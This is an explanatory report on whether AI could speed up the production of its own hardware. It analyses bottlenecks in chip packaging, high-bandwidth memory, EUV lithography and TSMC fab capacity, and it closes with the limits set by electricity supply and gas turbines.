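# Can AI Speed Up the Supply of Its Own Hardware?

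## What the question asks and how AI hardware is made

AI systems run on accelerators, which are chips built to do huge amounts of the arithmetic AI needs. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). A developer with more accelerators can train more capable models and run more copies of them. But making accelerators depends on a long chain of refineries, factories and power stations, most of which take years to expand.

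AI systems can do engineering work, and designing a chip or running a chip factory takes a great deal of it. So AI might increase the supply of the hardware it runs on. The additional hardware would yield more capable AI, which might increase the supply again. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, describes a bold version of this idea in its article *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. In that scenario, AI companies direct hundreds of millions of AI workers to speed up chip production, and robots later build the factories too. The article assumes these workers are available and does not assess whether or when they will be.

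AI could improve the supply of its own hardware in two ways. In the *chip technology loop*, AI improves the design and manufacture of chips, and the better chips improve AI. In the *chip production loop*, AI and robots build more chip factories, and the additional chips improve AI. How much either loop could achieve depends on how long each step in the supply chain takes.

### From silicon to a working accelerator

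An accelerator starts as a design. NVIDIA designs its products and hires other firms for every phase of manufacturing, according to *Business*, the opening part of its annual report. The most important of these firms is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the processor part of most leading AI chips. Customers have to plan with TSMC early. TSMC said on an earnings call that it now engages with customers at least two to three years in advance, according to remarks reproduced by the industry site SemiWiki.

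The physical work begins when specialist firms refine silicon to extreme purity, grow it into a cylindrical crystal and slice the crystal into wafers, thin discs that each carry many chips. Averroes' *Semiconductor Manufacturing Process*, a guide from a company that sells inspection software, lists twelve stages between the crystal and the packaged chip, and gives more than 1,000 process steps for an advanced processor. The usual figures for how long a chip takes to make begin at the "wafer start", when a blank wafer enters the fab (a factory that makes chips on wafers), so they exclude the time spent growing the crystal.

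TSMC's fabs then build up the circuit layer by layer. Machines deposit a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted parts and repeat the process. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, from machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, says a chip takes from 12 weeks to more than six months to make, depending mainly on how complex the process is. Advanced processors are towards the long end of that range. TSMC began mass production on its 3-nanometre (3nm) process in the second half of 2022. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had told investors beforehand to expect revenue from it only in the first quarter of 2023, because the wafers would take so long to finish.

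Other factories make the memory at the same time. An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce it. Slides by Hsu (2025), with material from the market research firm TrendForce, show the steps that ordinary memory does not need. The manufacturer etches holes through the silicon and fills them with copper to make vertical wires, grinds the wafer thin, and stacks and bonds the separate chips, or dies. A finished stack has eight or twelve layers of memory on top of a base die, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*. The bonding method affects production speed, since applying heat and pressure for each new layer takes longer than melting the solder of the whole stack at once.

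All this makes HBM slow to produce. In 2024, it took more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging, one and a half to two months longer than DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers, according to TrendForce figures in I-Connect007's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*. The memory maker usually stacks, packages and tests HBM as a unit before shipping it, according to mkwsemiconductors' *Five Fun HBM Facts*.

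Advanced packaging connects the processor to its memory. TSMC's main process for this, CoWoS, places the processor dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections. One package of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation holds two large processor dies and eight memory stacks. For chips in general, ECIA allows four to eight weeks for final assembly and test. Large accelerators may well need longer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, Hopper, and that its successor, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long.

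Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet do the final assembly and testing for NVIDIA. The product used to be a single card, but one liquid-cooled Blackwell system now connects 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. NVIDIA names the contractors in its annual report but doesn't say how long their work takes. Installation is comparatively quick. According to NVIDIA, the largest cloud companies brought the new Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

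Together, these stages take roughly eight to ten months, from blank wafer to working accelerator. This assumes that every factory already exists and has capacity for the order, and that a building with power is ready for the finished hardware.

Building a data centre takes longer than making the chips that go in it. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), drawing on data from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the time from the start of construction to operation at between just over a year and about 3.6 years. Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and its timelines include dates that developers expect to meet but haven't yet. Elon Musk's company xAI had its Colossus data centre in Memphis running in 122 days, though others had told it to expect 24 months, according to xAI's account in BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence*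 (2025). But xAI put Colossus in a former Electrolux factory, so the walls and roof were already there.

Building a data centre involves construction firms, power companies, the developer who finds the land, and the cloud company or AI laboratory that will use the machines. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that customers often have to secure land, power and the building's shell two or three years ahead. NVIDIA has begun to do this itself, and has reserved 4.25 gigawatts of capacity at a SoftBank Energy site for OpenAI's use. Chip production and data centre construction depend on each other. According to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США*, TSMC now sends specialists to the United States to check data centres' progress and whether they will have electricity, and it takes delays into account when it plans new factories.

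### Bottleneck, capacity, yield and lead time

A bakery can illustrate the terms. Each hour, its mixer can handle dough for 300 loaves, its oven can bake 100, and its staff can pack 150. These are the *capacities* of the three stages. The oven is the *bottleneck*, the stage whose capacity limits the output of the whole chain, so a faster mixer would not increase output. If 10% of the loaves burn, the *yield* is 90%, and 90 loaves an hour reach the shop. The owner orders a second, identical oven, which is ready for use six months later. Those six months are its *lead time*. The two ovens produce 180 good loaves an hour, but the staff can pack only 150, so packing becomes the new bottleneck and output rises by two thirds instead of doubling.

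Capacity is different from *cycle time*, which EmbeddedRelated defines as the time one product takes to get through a manufacturing process from start to finish. A wafer spends months in a fab, but finished wafers leave every day because thousands are in progress at once. Cutting the waiting between steps gets a customer its first chips sooner but doesn't necessarily raise monthly output. Shortening the bottleneck step does raise it. This is why the long tests matter. A tester that spends seven times as long on each package gets through a seventh as many.

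Lead times have grown with the scale of AI. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how developers once rented small amounts of existing computing power, but by the 2020s were buying tens of thousands of GPUs, with long negotiations and delivery times. To go further, they need new data centres and new fab capacity. The wait for chipmaking equipment has also grown, to as much as eight months, up from three to six, Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026.

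### Three kinds of relief

A company can ease a bottleneck by getting more out of its existing equipment, replacing the scarce input with something else, or building new capacity.

Manufacturers can get more from existing equipment, but only up to a limit. HBM yields, the share of output that is usable, were only around 50–60% in 2024, according to I-Connect007's *HBM3e Production Surge*. Raising them produces more memory from the same machines, and this can happen fairly quickly. Earlier HBM products needed at least two quarters of learning before yields became stable, as TrendForce noted in I-Connect007's *HBM3e 12-Hi Faces Yield Learning Curve and Customer Validation Challenges*. But going from 50–60% to 100% would be a one-time gain that multiplied output by 1.7 to 2, and the last few points are usually the hardest. Converting machines from one product to another is also limited, because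 it reduces capacity for the original product. TSMC is converting equipment from its older 5nm process to 3nm, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, which leaves fewer machines for 5nm chips.

Substitutes perform worse or cost more. A chip designer short of HBM could in principle turn to DDR5. In *Total Recall*, the investment bank analyst Naji puts the data rate of one HBM3E stack at 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes a second and that of one DDR5 module at 50 to 100 gigabytes a second, so matching one stack would take roughly 12 to 26 modules. The designer would also have to change the chip, which takes time. AI customers pay three to four times the price of ordinary memory for HBM, which suggests they consider DDR5 a poor substitute. Closer substitutes exist at other stages. For example, Intel's packaging technology EMIB competes with CoWoS, as Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains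 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*.

Building new capacity is the slow way to increase supply. When analysts asked about new fabs, Wei told them there were "no shortcuts." In the exchange that SemiWiki quoted, he said construction takes two to three years and reaching full output takes another one to two. A fab that a company approves today therefore reaches full output in three to five years. A company can keep adding fabs until machines, materials, skilled staff or electricity run out. That limit is far off, and each of those inputs has its own lead time.

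AI software that finds the causes of defects could show results within a few months, but might then have little left to find. Anything that sped up fab construction could eventually increase the chip supply much more, but the first additional chips would take years to arrive.

### AI as customer, as tool and as builder

People who say that AI is speeding up the supply of its own hardware may mean that demand for AI pays for expanding that supply, that AI tools help people expand it, or that AI systems expand it themselves.

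AI is clearly a major *customer* for hardware. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Its commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, mostly because of multiyear memory contracts in the latest quarter. Epoch AI cites reports that large customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the EUV machines to go in them.

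Spending more money does not always create capacity. AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so their designers could get more wafers by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. This gives AI more chips but does not increase the world's wafer output. Almost nobody else buys HBM or advanced packaging, so the designers had to wait for new capacity. Spending more also cannot eliminate the lead time. In August 2026, NVIDIA expected to grow by about 70% in its next fiscal year, although its customers' forecasts implied that it would double.

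AI also has a real effect as a *tool*, but the size of that effect is much harder to establish. NVIDIA says that Samsung uses its cuLitho software to achieve up to 20 times greater performance in computational lithography, the calculation of the patterns a machine must project to produce the right shapes on the wafer. NVIDIA sells the software, and its figure is the best case. Engineers run this calculation before production, so speeding it up does not by itself shorten the months a wafer spends in the fab. Much of the gain also comes from running the calculation on GPUs, which need not involve AI. Colette Kress, NVIDIA's chief financial officer, said on the same call that AI tools had made the company's engineers more productive, but she did not say by how much.

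AI as a *builder* remains a hypothesis. AI systems would do the engineering and robots the physical work, from the power supply to the finished chip, and people would no longer set the pace. 80,000 Hours points out that digital workers would soon be limited by their inability to act in the physical world, so its scenario needs many capable robots. There is a wide range between tool and builder, in which AI takes over more and more of the tasks and those that people keep can become the bottleneck.

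From here on, "accelerate" means to make the supply of hardware grow faster than it would for the same money with only people and conventional software. The term covers both AI as tool and AI as builder. Demand from AI customers is part of the baseline, because any other industry with as much to spend could have placed the same orders.

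## What limits the output of AI chips

Since 2024, the bottleneck in AI chip production has moved from advanced packaging to memory, and it is now moving towards processor wafers. Making processors and memory also depends on EUV machines, which are scarce too. One to three companies dominate each of these stages, so the world's supply of AI chips depends heavily on how fast they expand.

### Why each stage has so few suppliers

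Chipmakers print the finest layers of a chip with EUV light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. For the coarser layers they use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. EUV is much harder to work with because air and glass absorb it, so an EUV machine has to operate in a vacuum and direct the light with mirrors. A laser produces the light by turning droplets of molten tin into plasma. ASML, which buys its optics from the German company Zeiss, needed about two decades to get the system ready for mass production. A competitor would have to master the same technology and then persuade chipmakers to trust an unproven machine with their most expensive wafers.

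An EUV machine exposes one wafer at a time, and each wafer goes through again for every additional EUV layer. If a machine makes 1,000 passes a day and each wafer needs 20, the machine can serve 50 finished wafers a day. A chipmaker can raise that number with more machines, faster machines or a process with fewer EUV layers. TSMC's 3nm process shows how much the number of layers matters. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), reports that the first version had yield problems and cost too much for what it offered, and that more customers adopted the process once TSMC had a variant with far fewer EUV layers.

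Besides lithography, wafer processing needs machines that deposit, etch, clean and inspect each layer. They all stand in a cleanroom, a hall where filtered air keeps dust from ruining the chips. Chiam and colleagues say that a lack of cleanroom space stops TSMC from starting more 3nm wafers. Until builders finish a new hall, TSMC has nowhere to put more equipment. Few companies can afford such halls, and fewer get good yields in them. Mint puts TSMC's share of leading-edge chips above 90% and names only Samsung and Intel as other makers. Customers can't switch quickly either, because engineers design a chip for one manufacturer's process and have to redo much of the work for another's.

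HBM starts out on the same kind of wafer as DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, but Chiam and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit. For the newest generation, HBM4, their estimate rises to nearly four times as much. Part of the difference comes from the space that the vertical wires occupy, and part comes from stacking, since one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. If each of twelve layers had a 98% chance of coming through intact, only 78% of the stacks would work.

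Even the three established HBM makers struggle to reach the speed NVIDIA wants for HBM4, about 11 gigabits a second per data connection, at acceptable yields. In March 2026, Micron was making slower progress than SK Hynix and Samsung despite having made memory for decades, and a newcomer would start much further back.

Advanced packaging is the easiest of these stages to enter. The contractors ASE and Amkor have both done CoWoS work, and Intel has its own packaging technology. But packaging can still limit chip output. The silicon interposer under an accelerator has to be larger than the processor dies and memory stacks it carries, which limits how many packages each interposer wafer yields. Mint also reports that TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so processors from its Arizona fabs have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

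### From packaging to memory to logic

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each component went to four US chip designers (NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon) in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. The estimates cover the chip and its package but not racks or networking equipment.

Packaging was the first bottleneck. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. TSMC then expanded capacity, and the designers' share fell to roughly 80–85%.

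Memory became the bottleneck in 2025. The four designers' share of HBM jumped in the first quarter, and by the second half of the year they were using nearly all of it. China had been a major buyer, with Samsung alone shipping an estimated 7 million HBM stacks there in December 2024, until new US export controls closed off that market. This freed a lot of HBM for American designers, who absorbed it at once because they were making more chips and putting more memory in each. NVIDIA's B300, for example, carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice the 141 gigabytes on its older H200.

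The four designers spent $22 billion on AI chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for around $20 billion of the increase. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from about half at the start of 2024.

The four designers' high share does not prove a shortage. They would take most of the CoWoS output even in a glut, since hardly anyone else needs it. In May 2026, all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, which is better evidence for the memory shortage.

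Leading-edge logic wafers constrained output less in those two years, because AI used only about 11% of them and chip designers could outbid plenty of other customers for more. Designers are running out of customers to outbid on the 3nm process, which NVIDIA's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all use. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3nm output in 2026, counting accelerators, the general-purpose processors beside them and networking chips, and that it will take 86% in 2027. Taking every remaining wafer could in principle increase designers' supply by two thirds at a 60% share, but by only 16% at 86%. These shares come from SemiAnalysis' own model and cover one process, while Epoch AI's 11% covers all leading-edge logic, so comparing 11% with 86% exaggerates how fast AI's share is growing. The share is still clearly rising, and Epoch AI also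 expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

The memory shortage has not ended. In April 2026, ASML (2026) reported that memory makers had told it they were sold out for the year and that their supply constraints would last beyond it. Epoch AI expects the bottleneck to last through 2027. NVIDIA, the largest buyer, has signed multiyear memory contracts, which suggests that it doesn't expect the shortage to end soon either.

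Memory makers also have less financial reason to favour AI than they once did. HBM used to earn much better margins than ordinary memory, but the shortage raised DDR5 prices so much that DDR5 margins approached or even passed those on contracted HBM, according to Chiam and colleagues. They expect that AI customers will have to pay more to get memory makers to move more wafers to HBM, and that this will be clearest once the companies settle their 2027 prices.

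Several stages of production are now short of capacity at once, partly by design. TSMC plans its CoWoS packaging capacity around the 3nm wafers it expects to have, because packaging lines without processors would stand idle. If each supplier builds only as much as the scarcest input can support, relieving that input will raise output only a little before another stage becomes the bottleneck.

### What ASML and TSMC plan to build

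ASML raised its targets during 2026. In April it expected to ship at least 60 low-NA EUV machines that year and at least 80 in 2027. Low-NA machines are the standard type. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can handle, and the newer high-NA machines print finer detail. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 and planned 30% more for 2027, and said that it was investigating another 30% for 2028. It gave the same percentages for immersion DUV machines. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* converts them into approximate numbers of machines:

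| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | Immersion DUV machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 130 |
| 2027 (planned) | 85 | 170 |
| 2028 (under investigation in July) | 110 | 220 |

By October, ASML (2026) expected its planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 to fall short of customers' demand, and it was looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028. That might mean a dozen more EUV machines, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). Some customers want to place orders for 2029 and even 2030, which ASML is not yet accepting. It now asks for down payments large enough to discourage cancellations.

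ASML's chipmaking machines take more than a year to arrive after a customer orders them (Jacob, *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*, 2026). To ship more of them, ASML is assembling each one faster and using its floor space better, without new cleanrooms (Webull, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). The company broke ground on a large expansion in Eindhoven in September 2026, but will not complete the first phase until 2029 (CNA, *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply*, 2026). Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, has told investors that Zeiss and the other suppliers are not the limiting factor. If he is right, the constraint is in ASML's own factories.

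ASML is also making the machines faster. It has raised the speed of its current model, the NXE:3800E, from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. The next model, the NXE:3800F, should process 260, about 13% more. CNews' *Главная микроэлектронная компания мира расписалась в беспомощности. Литографов на всех не хватит* (2026) gives the new model's launch year as 2027, and ASML expects it to help with capacity around 2028. ASML aims to reach 330 wafers an hour by 2031, using a more powerful light source that it has already demonstrated.

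Owners of existing machines can get some of the benefit sooner by upgrading them. ASML (2026) said in July that many upgrades are mainly software and take little machine time to install, so output improves immediately. Demand from chipmakers is strong, and ASML's income from service and upgrades rose from €2.8 billion in the second quarter to €3.3 billion in the third.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in October that the company had nearly 20 fab projects under way. Observer counts 13 of them in Taiwan and says the total includes packaging plants. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that one new 3nm fab in Tainan should begin mass production in the first half of 2027 and another in the first half of 2028. A second fab in Arizona should begin mass production in the third quarter of 2027. Focus Taiwan describes it as a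 2nm fab, but Mint expects 2nm production in Arizona to begin only with the third fab, so the second will probably make 3nm chips. TSMC expects its 2nm capacity to more than double in 2027.

TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on plants and equipment in 2026. JPMorgan analysts expect it to spend $90 billion in 2027 and $109 billion in 2028, according to *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. They estimate that TSMC will add capacity for 117,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 175,000 in 2028, two to three times its usual annual expansion. TSMC has not confirmed these forecasts. The expansion has come so late partly because TSMC's capital spending did not exceed its earlier peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began.

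For now, even TSMC's largest customers have to compete for wafers. At the ground-breaking for the fifth Arizona fab, Wei told them, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you." Mint reports that he was joking, but Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, came on stage a few minutes later and asked him for more.

EUV machines may not be what TSMC lacks. In July, TSMC said it did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion. In October, Khaleej Times quoted an investor who called ASML "the bottleneck". Both could be right. ASML compares its supply with demand from all its customers, including memory makers and newcomers, and TSMC is the customer it has the most reason to keep satisfied. TSMC may therefore get its machines and still have to wait for cleanrooms, while other companies wait for machines.

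### How many chips an EUV machine can support

Data centre developers measure AI hardware by the power it draws, so a gigawatt of AI chips means enough accelerators, with their memory and supporting chips, to draw a gigawatt when running. About 3.5 EUV machines can support the production of one gigawatt of AI chips a year, according to an estimate attributed to SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel from a March 2026 podcast interview.

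ASML plans to ship about 85 machines in 2027. If all of them made chips for AI, the calculation would be:

85 machines ÷ 3.5 machines per gigawatt ≈ 24 gigawatts a year

The machines keep working after their first year, so this is a lasting addition to annual production. The 110 machines that ASML envisions for 2028 would add about 31 gigawatts to annual production on the same assumptions.

If all 85 machines ran 13% faster, each gigawatt would need 3.1 machines instead of 3.5, and the 85 would support about 27 gigawatts a year. Gaining those roughly three gigawatts with the older model would take 11 more machines, nearly the dozen extra that ASML might produce in 2028. A moderately faster model can therefore increase chip output as much as a substantial expansion of ASML's factory.

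In practice, the gain would be smaller. The faster model goes on sale during 2027, so many of that year's machines will be the old type. If half were new, the total would be about 26 gigawatts. According to the forum user nl, in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiWiki discussion of the SemiAnalysis article, Patel assumed an effective rate of 75 wafers an hour, about a third of the current model's rating. A pass takes 48 seconds at that rate and less than 16 at the rated 230. The new model would cut the rated time by only about two seconds. If the 32-second difference comes from waiting and maintenance, the effective rate would rise by 4% instead of 13%, and the 85 machines would support about 25 gigawatts. If it comes from longer exposures, which some layers need, a brighter light source would shorten those too, and the gain would be closer to 13%.

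Chipmakers also need EUV machines for phones, PCs and ordinary memory, so the assumption that all new machines serve AI is far too generous. If AI used 60% of the machines' time, roughly its share of 3nm wafers in 2026, the 24 gigawatts would fall to about 15. A machine also does not add to accelerator output until its owner has a cleanroom for it, the other equipment for the same layers, and enough HBM and packaging capacity to finish the accelerators. Machines that arrive in December produce no chips that year.

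All this makes 24 gigawatts an upper bound, but only if a gigawatt needs 3.5 machines, which the forum member doubted. ASML rates its recent models at about 165 to 220 wafers an hour, two to three times what Patel assumed. If machines achieved those speeds in production, a gigawatt would need only 1.2 to 1.6 of them, and 85 machines would support some 53 to 71 gigawatts. ASML measures these speeds under standard conditions with a fairly low dose of light, and working fabs have downtime, so the true capacity is likely to be well below 53 gigawatts. The forum member claimed no expertise and could not say how far below, and the estimate of 3.5 machines may be off by a factor of two.

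Patel used his assumptions to predict a limit of about 200 gigawatts for AI computing in 2030. At 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt, reaching that limit would take 700 machines, or more than eight years of shipments at the rate planned for 2027. Most of the EUV capacity in any year therefore comes from machines that chipmakers already own. Upgrading 100 of these from 220 to 230 wafers an hour would add as much capacity as four or five new machines, without any new cleanroom space.

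### Substitutes and their cost

Packaging has the most practical substitutes. TSMC can send work to ASE and Amkor, and NVIDIA used Amkor to package H200 chips for China. Intel's EMIB replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges under the edges of neighbouring dies, so it needs much less silicon. Chiam and colleagues report that Google and Amazon are adopting it for some of their chips. Designers have to adapt a chip to the new package, which takes engineering time, but the finished accelerator can perform about as well. This is probably why the packaging constraint eased first and why it is unlikely to last the longest.

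Using less HBM is harder, and designers are currently using more. Rubin has 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, should have about four times as much as Rubin. Companies such as Cerebras and Groq have designed accelerators that keep data in SRAM, a fast memory on the processor die itself. SRAM typically needs six transistors for each bit, while DRAM needs one transistor and a capacitor, so these designs need more leading-edge logic wafers, which are also scarce, to hold little data. A more modest option is to accept slower HBM. If NVIDIA lowered its target speed, more of the stacks that manufacturers already make would meet it, but each accelerator would receive data more slowly.

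Chipmakers can add capacity faster by converting production lines that make other products than by building new ones. TSMC is running its 3nm fabs beyond their nominal capacity and moving some process steps to other fabs with spare capacity. It is also converting 5nm equipment to 3nm, but AI customers want 5nm chips too, so some of them may get fewer wafers as a result. In July, ASML said chipmakers were trying to add a lot of capacity at 5nm and 4nm as well as 3nm.

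Phones are a larger potential source of wafers for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues calculated that if TSMC moved 5% of the 437,000 3nm wafers it had planned for smartphones in 2026 to AI, it could make about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs. Moving 25% would allow about 700,000 more. Both figures assume that the memory and packaging are available. Phone makers could give up wafers because expensive memory is already raising phone prices and reducing sales.

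The same kind of transfer is less effective for memory. A 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free about 7% of the world's DRAM, which in bits is nearly 80% of the demand for HBM in 2026. But HBM needs three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, so the freed wafers could produce only about a quarter of that demand. Chiam and colleagues expect shipments to fall by 10–15%, and believe memory makers have already planned for this. A 10% fall would free enough wafers to meet about a tenth of HBM demand.

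High-NA machines could reduce the number of EUV passes. According to ASML, customers have described replacing three exposures with one, which also cuts the process steps for that part of the chip from about 100 to 10. A high-NA machine costs around $400 million, twice as much as a low-NA one. Intel already uses high-NA machines on some layers of its 18A process and gets the same yields as with low-NA machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). But Jacob reports that Samsung plans to use them in mass production only by 2028, and TSMC by 2030. For most AI chips, that is too late to affect the shortage that ASML expects in 2027 and 2028.

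#### Chinese production without EUV

Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so Chinese chipmakers print fine patterns with DUV machines instead. They split a pattern that is too dense for one exposure into several sparser ones and print them in turn, with etching and deposition in between. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has made 7nm-class processors for Huawei this way. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, which lowers the yield.

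The customers' figures for high-NA give an idea of how much work extra exposures add, since avoiding two of them saved about 90 process steps. DUV machines partly make up for this by being faster than EUV machines. ASML's upgraded immersion DUV machines should handle 330 wafers an hour from 2027, according to CNews. If a layer needed three DUV exposures, one of these machines could finish 110 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for an EUV machine that printed the layer in one exposure. A fab would need about two DUV machines to replace each EUV machine, plus more equipment for the extra etching and deposition, and it would still get fewer working chips from each wafer.

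China buys many of these DUV machines from ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from there. The additional demand comes mainly from logic chipmakers that serve the domestic market. Chinese production can therefore add accelerators without using the world's EUV capacity. But it requires immersion machines, which are also in short supply, since ASML's warning about 2027 and 2028 covers them too. The United States could restrict sales of these machines further. The loss of Korean HBM separately limits Chinese output, because accelerators need memory wherever their processors are made.

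#### Musk's Terafab

Elon Musk wants to build his own fabs so that he no longer depends on TSMC. Terafab, a Tesla and SpaceX project in Texas, has not yet made a chip. The companies aim to produce a test chip in May or June 2027 and start volume production in the second half of 2028, but Musk has acknowledged that this schedule is very uncertain, Observer reports. He has spoken of a million wafers a month, according to the SemiWiki forum member's account of the Patel interview. That is more than eight times the capacity that JPMorgan expects TSMC to add in 2027.

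TSMC might take part in Terafab. Wei said in October that the two companies had held early talks, but that TSMC would have to run any shared fab to control production. A few days later, Musk repeated that Terafab would operate its own facilities, though he had also said that TSMC might sublease part of the site. Neither company has announced an agreement. A fab run by TSMC would be more likely to reach good yields quickly, because TSMC could bring an existing process and experienced staff.

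Terafab would need machines from ASML no matter who runs it. In July, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that ASML's planned increase in capacity already took Terafab's needs into account, Euronext reports. Terafab could add cleanrooms and compete with TSMC, but its EUV machines would come from the same limited supply that other chipmakers are trying to buy, 85 machines in 2027 and about 110 in 2028.

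## What limits the supply of electricity

The EUV machines that ASML plans to ship in 2027 could support at most about 24 gigawatts of new AI chips a year, if a gigawatt needs 3.5 machines. Running and cooling each year's new chips would take the output of about two dozen large new power stations. In the United States, developers now wait years for gas turbines, large transformers and grid connections, and a project cannot run until it has all its equipment.

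### Why national totals mislead

An AI data centre runs day and night, and its chips cost far more than the equipment that powers them. Jensen Huang told investors in 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50–60 billion. New gas turbines to power it would cost $2–2.5 billion. The owner therefore loses much more money from idle chips than from expensive electricity, and so wants *firm* power, which is available whenever needed, even on the hottest evening of the year.

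At the national level, meeting the growth in demand looks easy. The US Energy Information Administration expects American electricity consumption to grow by 2.1% in 2026 and 1.5% in 2027, according to Chen Li in *Industry Opportunities In Global Power Grid Construction*. The increase for 2026 is 90 billion kilowatt-hours, about what 10 gigawatts of power stations would generate running continuously all year. The country has built much more capacity than that in a single year.

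But annual totals don't show where and when the electricity is available. A wind farm that produces a surplus on spring nights in one state doesn't help a data centre in another state on a summer evening. A one-gigawatt data centre would add only about 0.2% to average US consumption, but for the local utility it would be like connecting about 800,000 homes to a single substation. The utility needs enough generators to meet this load at peak times, and enough lines and transformers to carry the power to the site. Chen Li notes that the US transmission network grew by only 3% over the past decade, compared with 7% in the European Union.

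### Gas turbines

Many developers want gas turbines because they provide power whenever it is needed and can be built next to the data centre. A turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through rows of blades, which turn a generator. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries dominate the market, and all three have more orders than they can fill.

In November 2026, Reuters reported estimates from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that worldwide orders exceed 100 gigawatts, while factories can produce 60 to 70 gigawatts a year. The order figure must cover something like a year's orders, because GE Vernova alone has more than 100 gigawatts under contract. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expect production capacity to reach 87 gigawatts in 2028, and cash.ch, which carried a German version of the same story, adds their forecast of 111 gigawatts for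 2030. GE Vernova (2026) has published its own targets:

| Year | World capacity (gigawatts a year) | GE Vernova's output (gigawatts a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60–70 | 20 (from the third quarter) |
| 2028 (forecast) | 87 | 24 |
| 2030 (forecast) | 111 | 30 |

The world's capacity to make turbines would grow by about 14% a year from 2026 to 2030, which is fast for heavy industry. But Jefferies puts demand at 129 gigawatts a year, so factories would fall 42 gigawatts short in 2028 and, if demand stayed the same, 18 gigawatts short in 2030. The queue keeps growing until production overtakes new orders. Data centres account for a large part of the demand. Jefferies estimates that those in the United States account for nearly 17 gigawatts in 2026 and could need more than three times as much by 2028, which would be over half of the world's forecast capacity.

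GE Vernova's queue has grown much faster than its output. The company had 62 gigawatts of gas equipment on order or reserved in September 2025, according to GE Vernova (2025), and 116 gigawatts nine months later. At 20 gigawatts a year, building that much would take almost six years. *KI-Stromhunger* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that by October the company expected to end 2026 with at least 130 gigawatts under contract.

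Scott Strazik, GE Vernova's chief executive, has since said that the total should reach at least 150 gigawatts by the end of 2027, which would mean the company was sold out through 2032. Both figures come from MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026), an automated summary of his remarks. The published production targets are consistent with the 2032 date. If output rose evenly between those targets and then stayed at 30 gigawatts, the company would deliver about 141 gigawatts from 2028 to 2032.

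Siemens Energy has a shorter queue. Its gas turbine backlog was 69 gigawatts at the end of June 2026, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. In the preceding three months, it took orders for 15 gigawatts, two and a half times the 6 gigawatts it shipped. At that rate of shipment, clearing the backlog would take just under three years, which fits the lead times of "three years or more" that its executives gave.

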